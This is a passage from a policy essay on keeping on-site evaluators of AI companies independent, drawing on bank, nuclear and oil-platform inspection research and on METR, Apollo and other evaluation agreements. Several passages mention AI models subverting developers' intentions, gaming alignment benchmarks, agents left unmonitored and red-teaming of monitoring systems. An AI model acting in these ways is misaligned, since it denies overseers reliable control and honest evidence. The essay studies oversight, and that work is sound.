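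A company can also host more than one evaluator. Charnock and colleagues recommend involving several organisations where one team lacks the necessary expertise. This lets the evaluators cover more, but two organisations check each other only if they examine the same thing separately. METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face break-in together, which added expertise but did not produce two independent verdicts.

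Another possibility is a standing official critic. *Regulatory Contrarians* (McDonnell and Schwarcz, 2011) describes people who are attached to a regulator and have privileged access to it, but whose budget, staff or priorities are independent. Their job is to study the regulator and the market it oversees, and to report problems. They rely on persuasion, using their position, reports and access to officials and the media. The paper finds four kinds in American finance: ombudsmen and consumer representatives, who deal only with consumer matters, and investigators and researchers, who are limited in the methods they use.

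The article claims only that contrarians can "modestly" reduce the risk that regulators fail to adapt their rules to new dangers, not that they can correct one examiner's view of one bank. Inspectors general resemble investigative contrarians, and at Davis-Besse and Southwest they explained the failures well, but only afterwards. A contrarian at an evaluators' organisation might be more useful if she could ask why part of a company's systems had gone untested for a year.

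### Larger teams on oil platforms

Direct tests of off-site review are hard to find. The best related evidence is about the number of inspectors on a team, and comes from offshore oil and gas platforms in the Gulf of Mexico. An agency may send more people to the platforms that worry it, so a simple comparison of large and small teams would be misleading. To avoid this problem, Muehlenbachs, Staubli and Cohen (2016), in *The Impact of Team Inspections on Enforcement and Deterrence*, used changes in team size caused by wind. Inspectors travel by helicopter, and when bad weather closed off part of a district, inspectors due to go there joined colleagues flying to the rest of it. The study covers 2,008 inspections from 2003 to 2010, about 70% of them by one person.

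An extra inspector added about 0.25 facility shut-ins per inspection, with a margin of error from roughly 0.02 to 0.48. A shut-in is an order to stop all production until the operator fixes the problem. The increase is very large compared with the average of about 0.02 for a one-person inspection. In a simpler analysis that ignored the weather, the increase was 0.03, a second inspector made no clear difference, and most of the effect came with the third.

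A larger inspection team can check more equipment, and its members may also find it easier to resist pressure. Stopping production on a large platform can cost over $900,000 a day, and staff have reportedly told inspectors things like "there goes my bonus". Muehlenbachs and colleagues consider both explanations but can't separate them. They also cite a study of nursing homes in which inspectors who identified with the industry were more likely to rate a home as compliant. Adding inspectors should reduce the influence of one such person, unless the others identify with the industry too.

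Unfamiliarity doesn't seem to explain the result, because the teams on windy days had previously visited the platforms about as often as other teams. An earlier version of the paper, Muehlenbachs, Staubli and Cohen's *The Effect of Inspector Group Size and Familiarity on Enforcement and Deterrence*, reported that inspectors who knew an offender better imposed milder sanctions. That finding is not among the later version's conclusions, so it deserves less weight.

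Harsher sanctions aren't necessarily better. The study found no statistically clear change in accidents over the following year, although accidents were rare enough that it could have missed a real improvement. The study is a reason not to let one evaluator decide alone, but because the extra inspectors were also on the platform, it doesn't show whether the second opinion should come from someone off site.

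### Assigned critics and sincere ones

An organisation could ask someone to argue against the on-site team. Charles Schwenk analysed the research on such "devil's advocates" in 1990. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), he found that people exposed to one made better judgements than people who were not.

Sincere opponents appear to do more good than assigned devil's advocates. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment in which each participant considered how much compensation to award in a case and learned that two others shared her preference for a low award. In some versions, another person argued for a high award, either because he believed in it or because the experimenter had asked him to play devil's advocate. He made the same arguments either way, so any difference in the participant's thinking between these two versions had to come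 from whether she thought he meant them.

*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) describes an earlier study in which a devil's advocate mainly led people to think of more support for the view they already held. The paper's own experiment tested whether it would help if people knew what the advocate really thought. Sincere dissent still led to more and better solutions than a devil's advocate, whether people knew the advocate believed his argument, knew he did not, or did not know his real opinion.

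Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, found much the same among 201 employees and managers working in groups of three. Groups tend to look for information that supports the option they already favour. Real disagreement among members at the start reduced this tendency more than the devil's advocate technique did, partly because it affected members' confidence.

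These results don't contradict Schwenk's, since he compared a devil's advocate with no critic. But they mostly concern the ideas people produce and the information they seek, and are weaker evidence on whether the final judgement is right. Evidence from outside the laboratory is less clear. *The impact of strategic dissent on organizational outcomes* (2018) reports that four decades of research on disagreement over company strategy had produced no consistent findings.

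An evaluators' organisation would still probably do better to choose a reviewer who already doubts the on-site team's approach than to ask a sympathetic colleague to pretend to. Such a reviewer can help even when she is wrong. Charlan Nemeth said in an interview with Behavioral Scientist, *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, that even a mistaken challenge to a unanimous majority frees other people to think for themselves.

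### When having to justify a judgement improves it

Expecting an outside review can change an evaluator's thinking before the review begins, much as Chinese audit partners became stricter when they knew another partner would replace them. Whether her thinking improves depends on who she expects to answer to and when she learns that she will be reviewed.

Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, asked 325 people for their opinions on four political issues, including capital punishment. Some answered in confidence. The others expected to justify their opinions to another participant, whom the researchers described as liberal, as conservative or not at all. Half of the 325 wrote down their thoughts before stating a position, and half did so afterwards.

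The researchers scored these thoughts from 1 to 7 for complexity, meaning how many sides of the issue a person considered and how well the person connected them. Among people who wrote first, those who had to answer to a stranger whose views they didn't know averaged 2.05, compared with 1.56 for those whose answers were confidential. Knowing the listener's views removed most of this gain (1.66 for a liberal listener and 1.76 for a conservative one), and people's stated opinions moved towards the listener's. Among people who had already committed themselves, having to answer to a stranger lowered the average from 1.64 to 1.39, and they spent their effort defending what they had said.

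People shifted their opinions towards a listener's known views only when they had time to write out their thoughts first. Tetlock and colleagues infer that these people had tried to see the issue from the listener's side and had partly adopted that view. Every week, a resident evaluator tries to see issues from the side of engineers whose opinions she knows well. An off-site reviewer has to compete for influence with these engineers, whom the evaluator sees far more often.

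Complex thinking isn't always accurate. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) cites experiments in which accountability made people's probability estimates more realistic, and others in which it made them put more resources into a failing plan or pay more attention to irrelevant details. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed this literature to work out which conditions produce which effect. In an interview for Beck's *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable* (2017), Philip Tetlock said accountability helps when people expect to answer to someone they respect, don't know that person's views, and feel no pressure to defend what they have already said or done. It also helps if they think the listener is well informed and cares about accuracy. If they consider the listener illegitimate, they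 may hold to their position more firmly or stop trying.

Few workplaces meet all these conditions. *Do the Right Thing*, an experiment with advertising professionals in a simulated meeting, found that accountability could lead them to stress the information their own constituency would find acceptable rather than the most accurate information.

An evaluator should therefore know from the start that someone will review her findings, and the review should come before she gives the company her rating. The organisation should also change the reviewer from time to time, because after a year with the same one she would know quite well what he wanted to hear.

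### What reviewers should see, and when

A reviewer who receives only the words "known and managed" has little to disagree with. With the test logs, he could see that the monitoring software missed six of forty tasks, and whether anyone had tried the second control on those six. But Charnock and colleagues suggest limiting what evaluators may take off-site, to protect companies' secrets. This is a reasonable precaution, but it could leave off-site reviewers with only summaries. To avoid this, a company could let a reviewer spend a few days reading the files in a secure room on its premises, without attending the team's meetings.

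The reviewer should write down his own rating before he sees the evaluator's. If he reads hers first, he is likely to ask only whether it is defensible, which it usually will be in doubtful cases. De Dreu and Weingart cite another study by Schulz-Hardt in which teams made better decisions when their members had disagreed before the discussion began. Both ratings should stay on file, because having to agree on a single rating may soften the harsher one, as the need for consensus seems to have done at the New York Fed.

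Tetlock and Mellers warn that reviewers miss errors when they think too much alike, or when dogmatic superiors have intimidated them. They add that procedural checks can become rituals in which colleagues do each other favours. AI safety is a small field, so an evaluator, her reviewer and the company's safety staff may well have trained together and have friends in common. A security engineer from a bank would know less about language models, but she would be less likely to share the group's assumptions about which failures matter.

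### False alarms

Outsiders also get things wrong, often because they lack context. A major reason to put evaluators on site is that files leave out much of what matters, so a reviewer who has only the files will sometimes see danger where there is none. If the company has to act on every such mistake, its staff will soon stop taking reviewers seriously.

Suppose an on-site team has rated 100 flaws tolerable and is wrong about ten of them. An outside reviewer disputes seven of those ten ratings, but also 18 of the 90 correct ones. If the reviewer's opinion always prevailed, objectors to outside review would be right that it made things worse, because the number of wrong ratings would rise from ten to 21, including three the reviewer missed and 18 the reviewer introduced.

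But his objections can prompt new tests instead of deciding the ratings. If each of his 25 objections leads to a new test that gives the right answer 90% of the time, the expected number of wrong ratings falls from ten to between five and six. A reviewer can therefore nearly halve the team's errors even when most of his objections are wrong.

The gain from an outside reviewer shrinks quickly if he thinks like the team. If he shares the assumption behind five of the team's ten mistakes, he will never object to those five, and the expected number of wrong ratings falls only to about 8.7. His false alarms would still take as much work to check.

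When outside reviewers disagree with the on-site evaluator, the disputed point has to be tested wherever possible. If the two sides only discuss it, the evaluator will usually win, because she knows the systems better and can always mention something that isn't in the files.

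## What safeguards do today's on-site evaluators at AI companies have?

An outside reviewer can recheck an embedded evaluator's judgement only if the contract lets the evaluator's evidence leave the company. AI companies and their evaluators have published many of their terms on access and confidentiality, but much less about the issues bank and nuclear regulators focus on, such as how long one person may stay at a firm and where they may work afterwards.

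The terms on publication have improved a good deal in a year. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from its agreements with outside testers, who needed the company's written approval before publishing anything. OpenAI treated the terms of the agreement and the testers' results on unreleased models as its own confidential information. It offered to pay the testers, though some declined, and payment did not depend on the results. In early 2026, the companies in METR's *Frontier Risk Report* had a similar power to approve what non-public information METR could disclose, after it wrote each of them a private report.

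Most of the agreements since September instead let the evaluator publish without the company's approval, subject to a redaction right, which is the company's contractual power to remove specified kinds of information from a report before publication. An evaluator who needs approval for a whole report has a reason to write one that the company will approve. Under a redaction right, the company can remove evidence but not an unwelcome conclusion, and the evaluator can usually tell readers that something is missing.

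### What the agreements provide

The agreements differ most in how much of the company an evaluator can see, and for how long. A dash marks a term that neither side appears to have made public.

| Arrangement | Access | Time on site | Money | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Employee-like, with internal tools | Ongoing | No fee for the November assessment, but free use of AI models | No company veto; Anthropic can redact non-public information |
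| Accenture at Anthropic | Less than METR's | — | Each side expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years | More limited than METR's |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers | Four months | — | Two reports, subject to redactions and delays |
| METR at OpenAI | Model versions and records from one large training run | — | — | Own findings, subject to redactions and delays |
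| Transluce at OpenAI | An agreed list, which OpenAI may extend | Six weeks | — | Own findings, subject to redactions and delays |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models | — | — | Some findings; the main readers are OpenAI's researchers |

Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and a workspace, according to EconoTimes. Anthropic cannot suppress the evaluators' conclusions, but it can still remove the evidence, so Boero (2026) is only partly right to say in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the company would not be able to silence them. Anthropic says that its evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally.

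METR meets the financial part of that test more easily than the operational part. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August, according to its *Updates*, so it can pay its own staff. But its staff at Anthropic use the company's desks and equipment. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR also accepted free tokens (in effect, free use of an AI model), mostly to analyse data. If the model was Anthropic's own, as seems likely, METR was using the company's product to help interpret evidence about the company.

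Accenture has a commercial interest that METR lacks. It earns money by helping businesses use AI, and in December 2025 it announced a partnership with Anthropic to bring Claude to its clients, so a harsh finding about Claude could cost it sales. Anthropic says that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the evaluation work, which includes attacking models to find weaknesses, assessing their alignment and testing safeguards. Anthropic acknowledges that embedded evaluation has no settled funding system and no standards for what evaluators should see or how they should report.

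OpenAI's four assessors each examine an agreed subject, and Mowshowitz quotes the terms at length. Apollo Research will test four claims:

- Training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Anyone monitoring a model would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well. METR can set its own priorities, but only within that run.

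Apollo can't publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This could protect against capture by giving evaluators a reason to check what engineers say rather than trust it because many of them agree. But the rule will favor reassuring statements, because OpenAI has more reason to attest to them than to embarrassing ones. Suppose employees make ten reassuring statements and ten worrying ones, none of which Apollo can verify. If OpenAI attests to all the reassuring statements but only four of the worrying ones, readers will see mostly reassuring statements when the originals were evenly split. Apollo is allowed to say when OpenAI has refused an attestation and explain how this limits its conclusions, so readers could learn that unfavorable information might be missing.

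Goodfire's role is the least like a supervisor's. It will analyse the inner workings of OpenAI's models to help monitor and debug their training. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also mentions a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal counts in favour of Goodfire's independence, but the firm still has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, which might make another offer.

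### What the agreements leave out

None of the six arrangements appears to have a published rotation rule. The shorter OpenAI pilots hardly need one, but METR's access at Anthropic is ongoing and the two organisations already know each other well. METR's list of updates includes five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. In the same period, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring systems, and METR tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release. Familiarity could build up across these short projects if the same people did much of the work.

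The evaluators also appear to face no published cooling-off period meant to protect their judgement. In one case, METR disclosed that a member of the team behind its November assessment had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it, according to Bot Mutiny. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. This precaution was weaker than the rule for American federal officials, who must normally withdraw from matters affecting a company while they negotiate for a job there. But METR did tell its readers about the offer, which they would probably never have heard of otherwise.

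An embedded evaluator who thinks managers are ignoring a danger seems to have no guaranteed route to the company's board. In the September commitment that Gyges quotes, Amodei gave evaluators the job of reporting incidents but did not name anyone who had to receive the reports. The evaluator could publish instead, but publication is slow and the company can redact the evidence. California's whistleblower law does not cover the evaluator either.

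METR does have the good habit of disclosing disagreement among its staff. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR presented its main November estimate as the judgement of most of the people who worked on it. An organisation that insisted on consensus, as the New York Fed did before 2008, would have hidden that disagreement.

### The November assessment

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the fullest test of these terms so far. METR aimed to measure how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at the company from 12 August to 29 October, or roughly 28 person-weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. The work began a month before Amodei's commitment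 and two months before Anthropic announced employee-like access, so later assessments may go deeper.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. Much of the estimate comes from Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025 those scores had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

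When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR said the difference might be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. METR also guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On a simple reading, if the pace doubled, it would have risen by only about a fifth without AI.

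Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it redacted the material because it was confidential and could help competitors move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether METR's findings depended on that evidence. It used that right, published a table of what it could and could not discuss, and acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

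These redactions make cognitive capture especially hard to detect. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. In experiments, loyalty to a client swayed auditors when the evidence was ambiguous in this way. A reader who suspected METR of leaning towards Anthropic's interpretation would need to see the evidence to find out. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) lists among the central conclusions that METR observed no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. Readers have to take this important claim largely on trust.

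A British parliamentary committee has tried to see the missing evidence. Its chair, Liam Byrne, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November, and the company refused a week later. White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, accepted on Anthropic's behalf that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off the company was still assessing. Byrne (2026), in a reply with the same title, asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. His argument seems sound. Anthropic withheld the material because competitors could use it, and a confidential copy would reach them only if somebody leaked it. With technical help, the committee could then compare METR's interpretation with the evidence.

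It is hard to say which answer to the main question a captured evaluator would have favored. Amodei had been arguing since September that AI was increasingly building its own successors and that the industry should slow down. A finding of rapid acceleration supports that argument, and it may also impress investors. White told the committee that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions. So the main finding, though alarming, isn't strong evidence of METR's independence.

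A smaller disagreement, over how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research, is more informative. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that the speedup was considerable but less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two in the private version and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, though it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. METR made this criticism publicly, and could make it only because it had read the private version.

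METR could not stop Anthropic from narrowing the assessment, however. Midway through, the company dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached a conclusion about this. It could report the cancellation but, unlike a bank examiner, had no power to insist on the check. METR also noted that its willingness to criticise redactions might affect its future access to companies.

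### Standards that evaluators have proposed

More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations published the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), on 18 September, the day Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture. They asked for independent evaluators, several evaluating organisations with different expertise, openness about methods and findings, protection from retaliation, and the same access as a highly privileged employee.

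The signatories' definition of independence rules out other significant commercial business with the company, as well as payment that depends on the findings. METR appears to meet this condition at Anthropic. Accenture would have trouble meeting it if its work with Claude counts as significant.

OpenAI's programme partly meets the second condition because it involves four organisations. They mostly study different things, but METR and Apollo Research will both look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own monitoring may have missed. Any disagreement between their findings would be worth knowing about, and the signatories want companies to let evaluators publish such differences.

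The condition on openness is weaker than it appears. It would let a company redact information only to protect critical interests, within a limited time, but those interests include intellectual property and public safety. Anthropic could argue that almost everything it removed in November qualified, since it says the material could speed up other developers. The signatories did not propose anyone to settle disputes over what qualifies. They did ask for prompt and unfiltered communication between evaluators and the company's board, which the current agreements seem to lack.

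To guard against retaliation, they want evaluators to be protected from lawsuits and to have funding they can count on even after an unflattering report. METR's $71 million helps with funding but can't replace access. OpenAI's pilots fall well short of the fifth condition. Jacob Steinhardt, Transluce's chief executive, signed the letter in a personal capacity, and two months later Transluce accepted access that it describes as not comparable to an employee's. Accepting may have been sensible, since six weeks of limited access is better than none, but it suggests that evaluators have little bargaining power.

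The AI Evaluator Forum wants conditions like these written into enforceable standards. It points to its own AEF-1 standard, a set of terms for credible evaluations, and cites METR's *Frontier Risk Report* as one of the early uses. EconoTimes quotes Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, as saying that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Somebody else can check the result of a repeatable test without sharing the first evaluator's opinion of the company.

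Most of the letter deals with what a company might do to an evaluator who disagrees with it. If an evaluator has come to share the company's view, protection from retaliation and money that doesn't depend on her findings won't make her doubt those findings. The condition about differing viewpoints is the most likely to help against cognitive capture. The signatories don't mention rotating evaluators, and they cover evaluators' later jobs only through a general duty to disclose and reduce conflicts of interest.

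Charnock and colleagues recommend quarterly public reports, which would at least give outsiders a series of judgements to compare. Apollo Research argued for embedded evaluation largely on the grounds of access, which would help an evaluator learn more but wouldn't give anyone a way to tell whether her judgement had shifted over time.

### Can METR be independent of Anthropic?

Gyges bases much of the case against METR on METR's own disclosures that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works out of Constellation, a research centre that hosts some AI company staff. Gyges argues that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people she audited would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest, and that under similar rules METR would probably have to withdraw from evaluating Anthropic.

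These are the kinds of ties that Kwak expected to influence regulators, and they exist before an evaluator starts work on site. Gyges credits METR for its candour, and METR does warn readers in the disclosure to be careful. But METR doesn't say how far to discount its findings, and it may not know, since people tend to underestimate this kind of influence on themselves.

An audit-style ban would also be harder to apply in AI than in accounting. A large accounting firm can usually find a qualified partner who has never met the client. Few people can judge whether an AI company's internal monitoring works, and many of them have worked, studied or lived with somebody at one of the companies. Excluding people with close personal ties to the staff they assess would be more practical, and METR could do that without giving up the whole assignment.

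Gyges also thinks METR has too few people. Six are now at Anthropic, which is more than the two and a half who produced the November assessment but less than half as many as the Federal Reserve had on each of its teams for the largest banks in 2014. A small team has to choose what to examine and will often need to ask the company's staff where to look.

METR's record is the best evidence that it can criticise Anthropic. In May METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. It found that a survey Anthropic had relied on provided little evidence about the overall risk, because of its sample size, question wording and other problems. Anthropic still let METR's staff in that August and gave them employee-like access in October. This is only one case, but it suggests that a company won't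 necessarily drop an evaluator after the first bad review.

The pressure has been fairly mild so far, though. In November METR still agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. Both METR and Anthropic would face much more pressure if METR found that the company should stop using a valuable model.

A second reply would reduce the need to trust METR. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish enough evidence for readers to form their own views on difficult scientific questions. This would also make it harder for a company to get away with choosing an overly friendly evaluator. She accepts that outsiders will still have to trust evaluators not to lie. She thought METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in came close to this standard, and that a careful reader's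 interpretation of it would be about as good as her own.

This is a persuasive answer to worries about capture, since it works even if the evaluator doesn't know she is biased. But it depends on what the company allows to be published. Cotra expected redactions to get in the way of complete openness, and six weeks later Anthropic removed most of the best evidence from METR's assessment. Readers can judge METR's work on the break-in for themselves, but they have to trust METR for much of the November assessment.

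Some of the argument is about METR's role. In an older post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. In the passage Gyges quotes, Amodei called embedded evaluation "the key step for verifiability of any pacing commitments". Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) described METR as an independent monitoring group.

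Cotra doubts that anyone can verify much yet, because companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague to prove or disprove. She would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence. METR's staff have already done this kind of work and told the public things it would not otherwise know. Gyges is more convincing about holding Anthropic to its promises, which METR has neither the staff nor the power to do.

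The main complaint about OpenAI's programme is that it gives evaluators too little access. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because the evaluators are credible and OpenAI invited them voluntarily. But he says it falls short of Sam Altman's promise of employee-level access, and reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable. An evaluator with narrow access for a few weeks has less time to start thinking like the company, but depends more on what its staff choose to explain.

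### What American legislation would change

The present arrangements are voluntary, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has to keep a particular evaluator. Anthropic has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, and OpenAI presents its own programme as fulfilling the same pledge.

The draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It has one Republican backer, according to Transformer's December report on the bills in Congress. The act would also make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions, and would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. An evaluator with a legal right to be on site would not have to worry about losing access over a harsh report, but her agency's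 leaders could tell her to raise fewer objections, as the leaders of the banking agencies recently did.

Amodei's own proposal, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. White's letter also mentions a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. Amodei suggested that a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Sacks meant the older kind of capture that Stigler described.

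A company would have much more reason to influence an evaluator's judgement if that judgement helped decide whether the company had to wait. At twice the historical pace, a delay of 60 to 90 days would set a company back by four to six months of progress at the old rate. METR's estimate of that pace could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, so an evaluator could favour the company without stating a figure she thought was wrong.

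## Which remedies fit on-site supervision of AI?

Most of the rules missing from AI companies' agreements are standard in banking and nuclear power, so a company could add them to its next contract fairly quickly. But regulators designed those rules for industries with large inspectorates, slow-changing equipment and a legal right of entry. AI evaluators work under different conditions, which make some remedies harder to apply and others easier.

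### Conditions peculiar to AI companies

Charnock and colleagues think a ban on everyone with past connections to an AI company would be impractical and undesirable because so few experts can do this work. They also expect evaluators' organisations to take staff off other work, such as testing models before release.

Many of these experts already know one another. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces links among AI companies, charities and the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum. One METR board member, for example, used to be a founding adviser to Transluce. Bak-Coleman argues that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund the charities that set up the evaluators. These links don't show that anyone changed a finding because of them. For cognitive capture, it probably matters more that evaluators and company staff often held similar beliefs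 about AI before they met on site.

METR also knew its hosts well. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports since March 2023. METR produced 12 of them in partnership with developers, all on models from OpenAI or Anthropic.

Companies can probably pay evaluators much more than their current employers do, but there seem to be no published figures on the difference. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) describes a hypothetical job offer that quadruples an evaluator's salary and adds shares.

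The systems also change within months, and sometimes within a day. Charnock and colleagues report that during METR's pilot in March, METR found a bug that had left some AI agents unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it less than 24 hours later. Fast repairs are good for safety, but a reviewer who arrives a month later can't check the original finding unless somebody has kept the old version.

Evaluators also have few agreed measurements, so they rely heavily on their own judgement. Cotra writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that training may have just taught models to do well on alignment benchmarks. Evaluators also know that the company can withdraw their access, and only a few other companies have comparable models to study.

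### Relying on AI to read the evidence

A company's AI agents produce far more records than six people can read, so evaluators use AI models to search the records. METR says that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. A company's own model may therefore influence what an evaluator notices about that company.

Recent experiments suggest that AI assistants can shift their users' judgements. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026), a study of gender bias in students' writing, cites a 2025 study in which politically biased models changed people's opinions and how they allocated resources. It also cites a 2026 study in which biased autocomplete suggestions changed writers' attitudes, often without their noticing. But a 2023 study of AI-assisted peer review found no gender bias in students' work, probably because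 the assistant's suggestions had no measurable bias.

A model can also change an opinion while helping someone express it. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) simulated tools that help people write posts for online platforms. In at least one case, the model's text was systematically more favourable to the topic than the original.

None of these studies tested evaluators. An evaluator can check a model's answer against the logs, so the effect on her may be smaller. But it could be larger if she asks a model to pick out the worrying transcripts, because she never sees the ones it leaves out. This can cause problems even if the model doesn't favour its maker. If all six members of a team use the same model, they share its blind spots, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

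Evaluators could repeat part of the analysis with another developer's model. To keep the company's records from reaching a competitor, they could run a model with downloadable weights on the company's own machines. They should also read a random sample of transcripts themselves. If a model marks 10,000 transcripts harmless and an evaluator reads a random 300 of them without finding a problem, she can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% are harmful, but nearly 100 could still be harmful.

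### Rotation

Rotation limits how far an evaluator's judgement can shift at one company, but does little about beliefs she brought with her. The evidence is moderately good, especially from medical device factories, but it concerns visiting inspectors rather than resident ones.

Charnock and colleagues point out that rotation interrupts continuity and requires both enough evaluators and time for newcomers to learn each developer's systems. However, losing a long-serving evaluator's knowledge may matter less in AI than at a nuclear plant, because that knowledge goes out of date anyway. In the simple model used earlier, the best term was about 2.5 years for a supervisor who learned fairly quickly. If half of what she knew went out of date each year and she relearned at the same pace, the best term would fall to about 2.1 years.

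#### A team of six

Suppose a team of six works in staggered two-year terms, so that one person is replaced every four months. If learning the systems takes three months, each person spends three of their 24 months learning. On average, this takes up an eighth of the team's capacity, or three-quarters of one person. With one-year terms, someone is replaced every two months and the share rises to a quarter, or one and a half people.

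If all six were replaced at once every two years, the average loss would still be an eighth, but for three months nobody on the team would know the systems well. Nobody would remember what the previous team had worried about. Staggered terms avoid both problems and ensure that somebody on the team has arrived fairly recently.

Deciding where evaluators should go next is harder. If three companies each hosted six evaluators, the 18 could rotate among the companies without any new recruits. But companies would be unlikely to welcome someone who had just spent two years learning a competitor's secrets, or to want their own evaluator to go straight to a competitor.

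A six-month break between companies would give some of those secrets time to become outdated. Each evaluator would then spend two years out of every two and a half on site, so the three teams would need 22 or 23 people instead of 18. That is a substantial increase for a small field, but the people on a break could train newcomers and develop tests.

Two-year staggered terms seem a reasonable starting point. If an organisation can't find enough people, extending some terms and increasing off-site review would be better than leaving posts empty.

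### Cooling-off periods

A cooling-off period makes a job at the assessed company less attractive as a reward for leniency. There is good evidence that the hope of a job can bias decisions, but much weaker evidence that a one-year wait prevents this.

Charnock and colleagues suggest that a ban on an evaluator's later employment could apply to the assessed developer or its competitors, and admit that it could make recruitment harder. A long ban on joining any frontier company would rule out many of the jobs for which she is best qualified and leave her few other possible employers. A ban of a year or two on joining only the company she assessed would restrict her less and still cover the job most likely to bias her.

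Evaluators' organisations also need a rule for job offers made during an assessment. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard includes a question on whether staff work for the company while evaluating it. Bak-Coleman points out that this question doesn't cover pending job offers, recent employment or past consulting. METR could therefore accurately answer no in November, despite one evaluator's job talks with Anthropic. The journal PNAS, by contrast, asks contributors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

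If the company approaches an evaluator with an offer, she should therefore report it at once and stop assessing the company while she considers it. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) already removes people from an evaluation if they have a financial interest in the organisation being evaluated.

Past employment calls for a milder rule, because former employees may understand the systems best. Bak-Coleman cites the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology, which let experts with relevant industry ties join discussions but not vote on the affected recommendations. An evaluators' organisation could likewise let a former employee explain the company's systems but not set the final ratings.

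Ties to a competitor can bias an evaluator towards harshness. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI. As Bak-Coleman notes, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it, but the stake alone would not disqualify Goodfire from assessing OpenAI.

### Pooled funding and assignment by a third party

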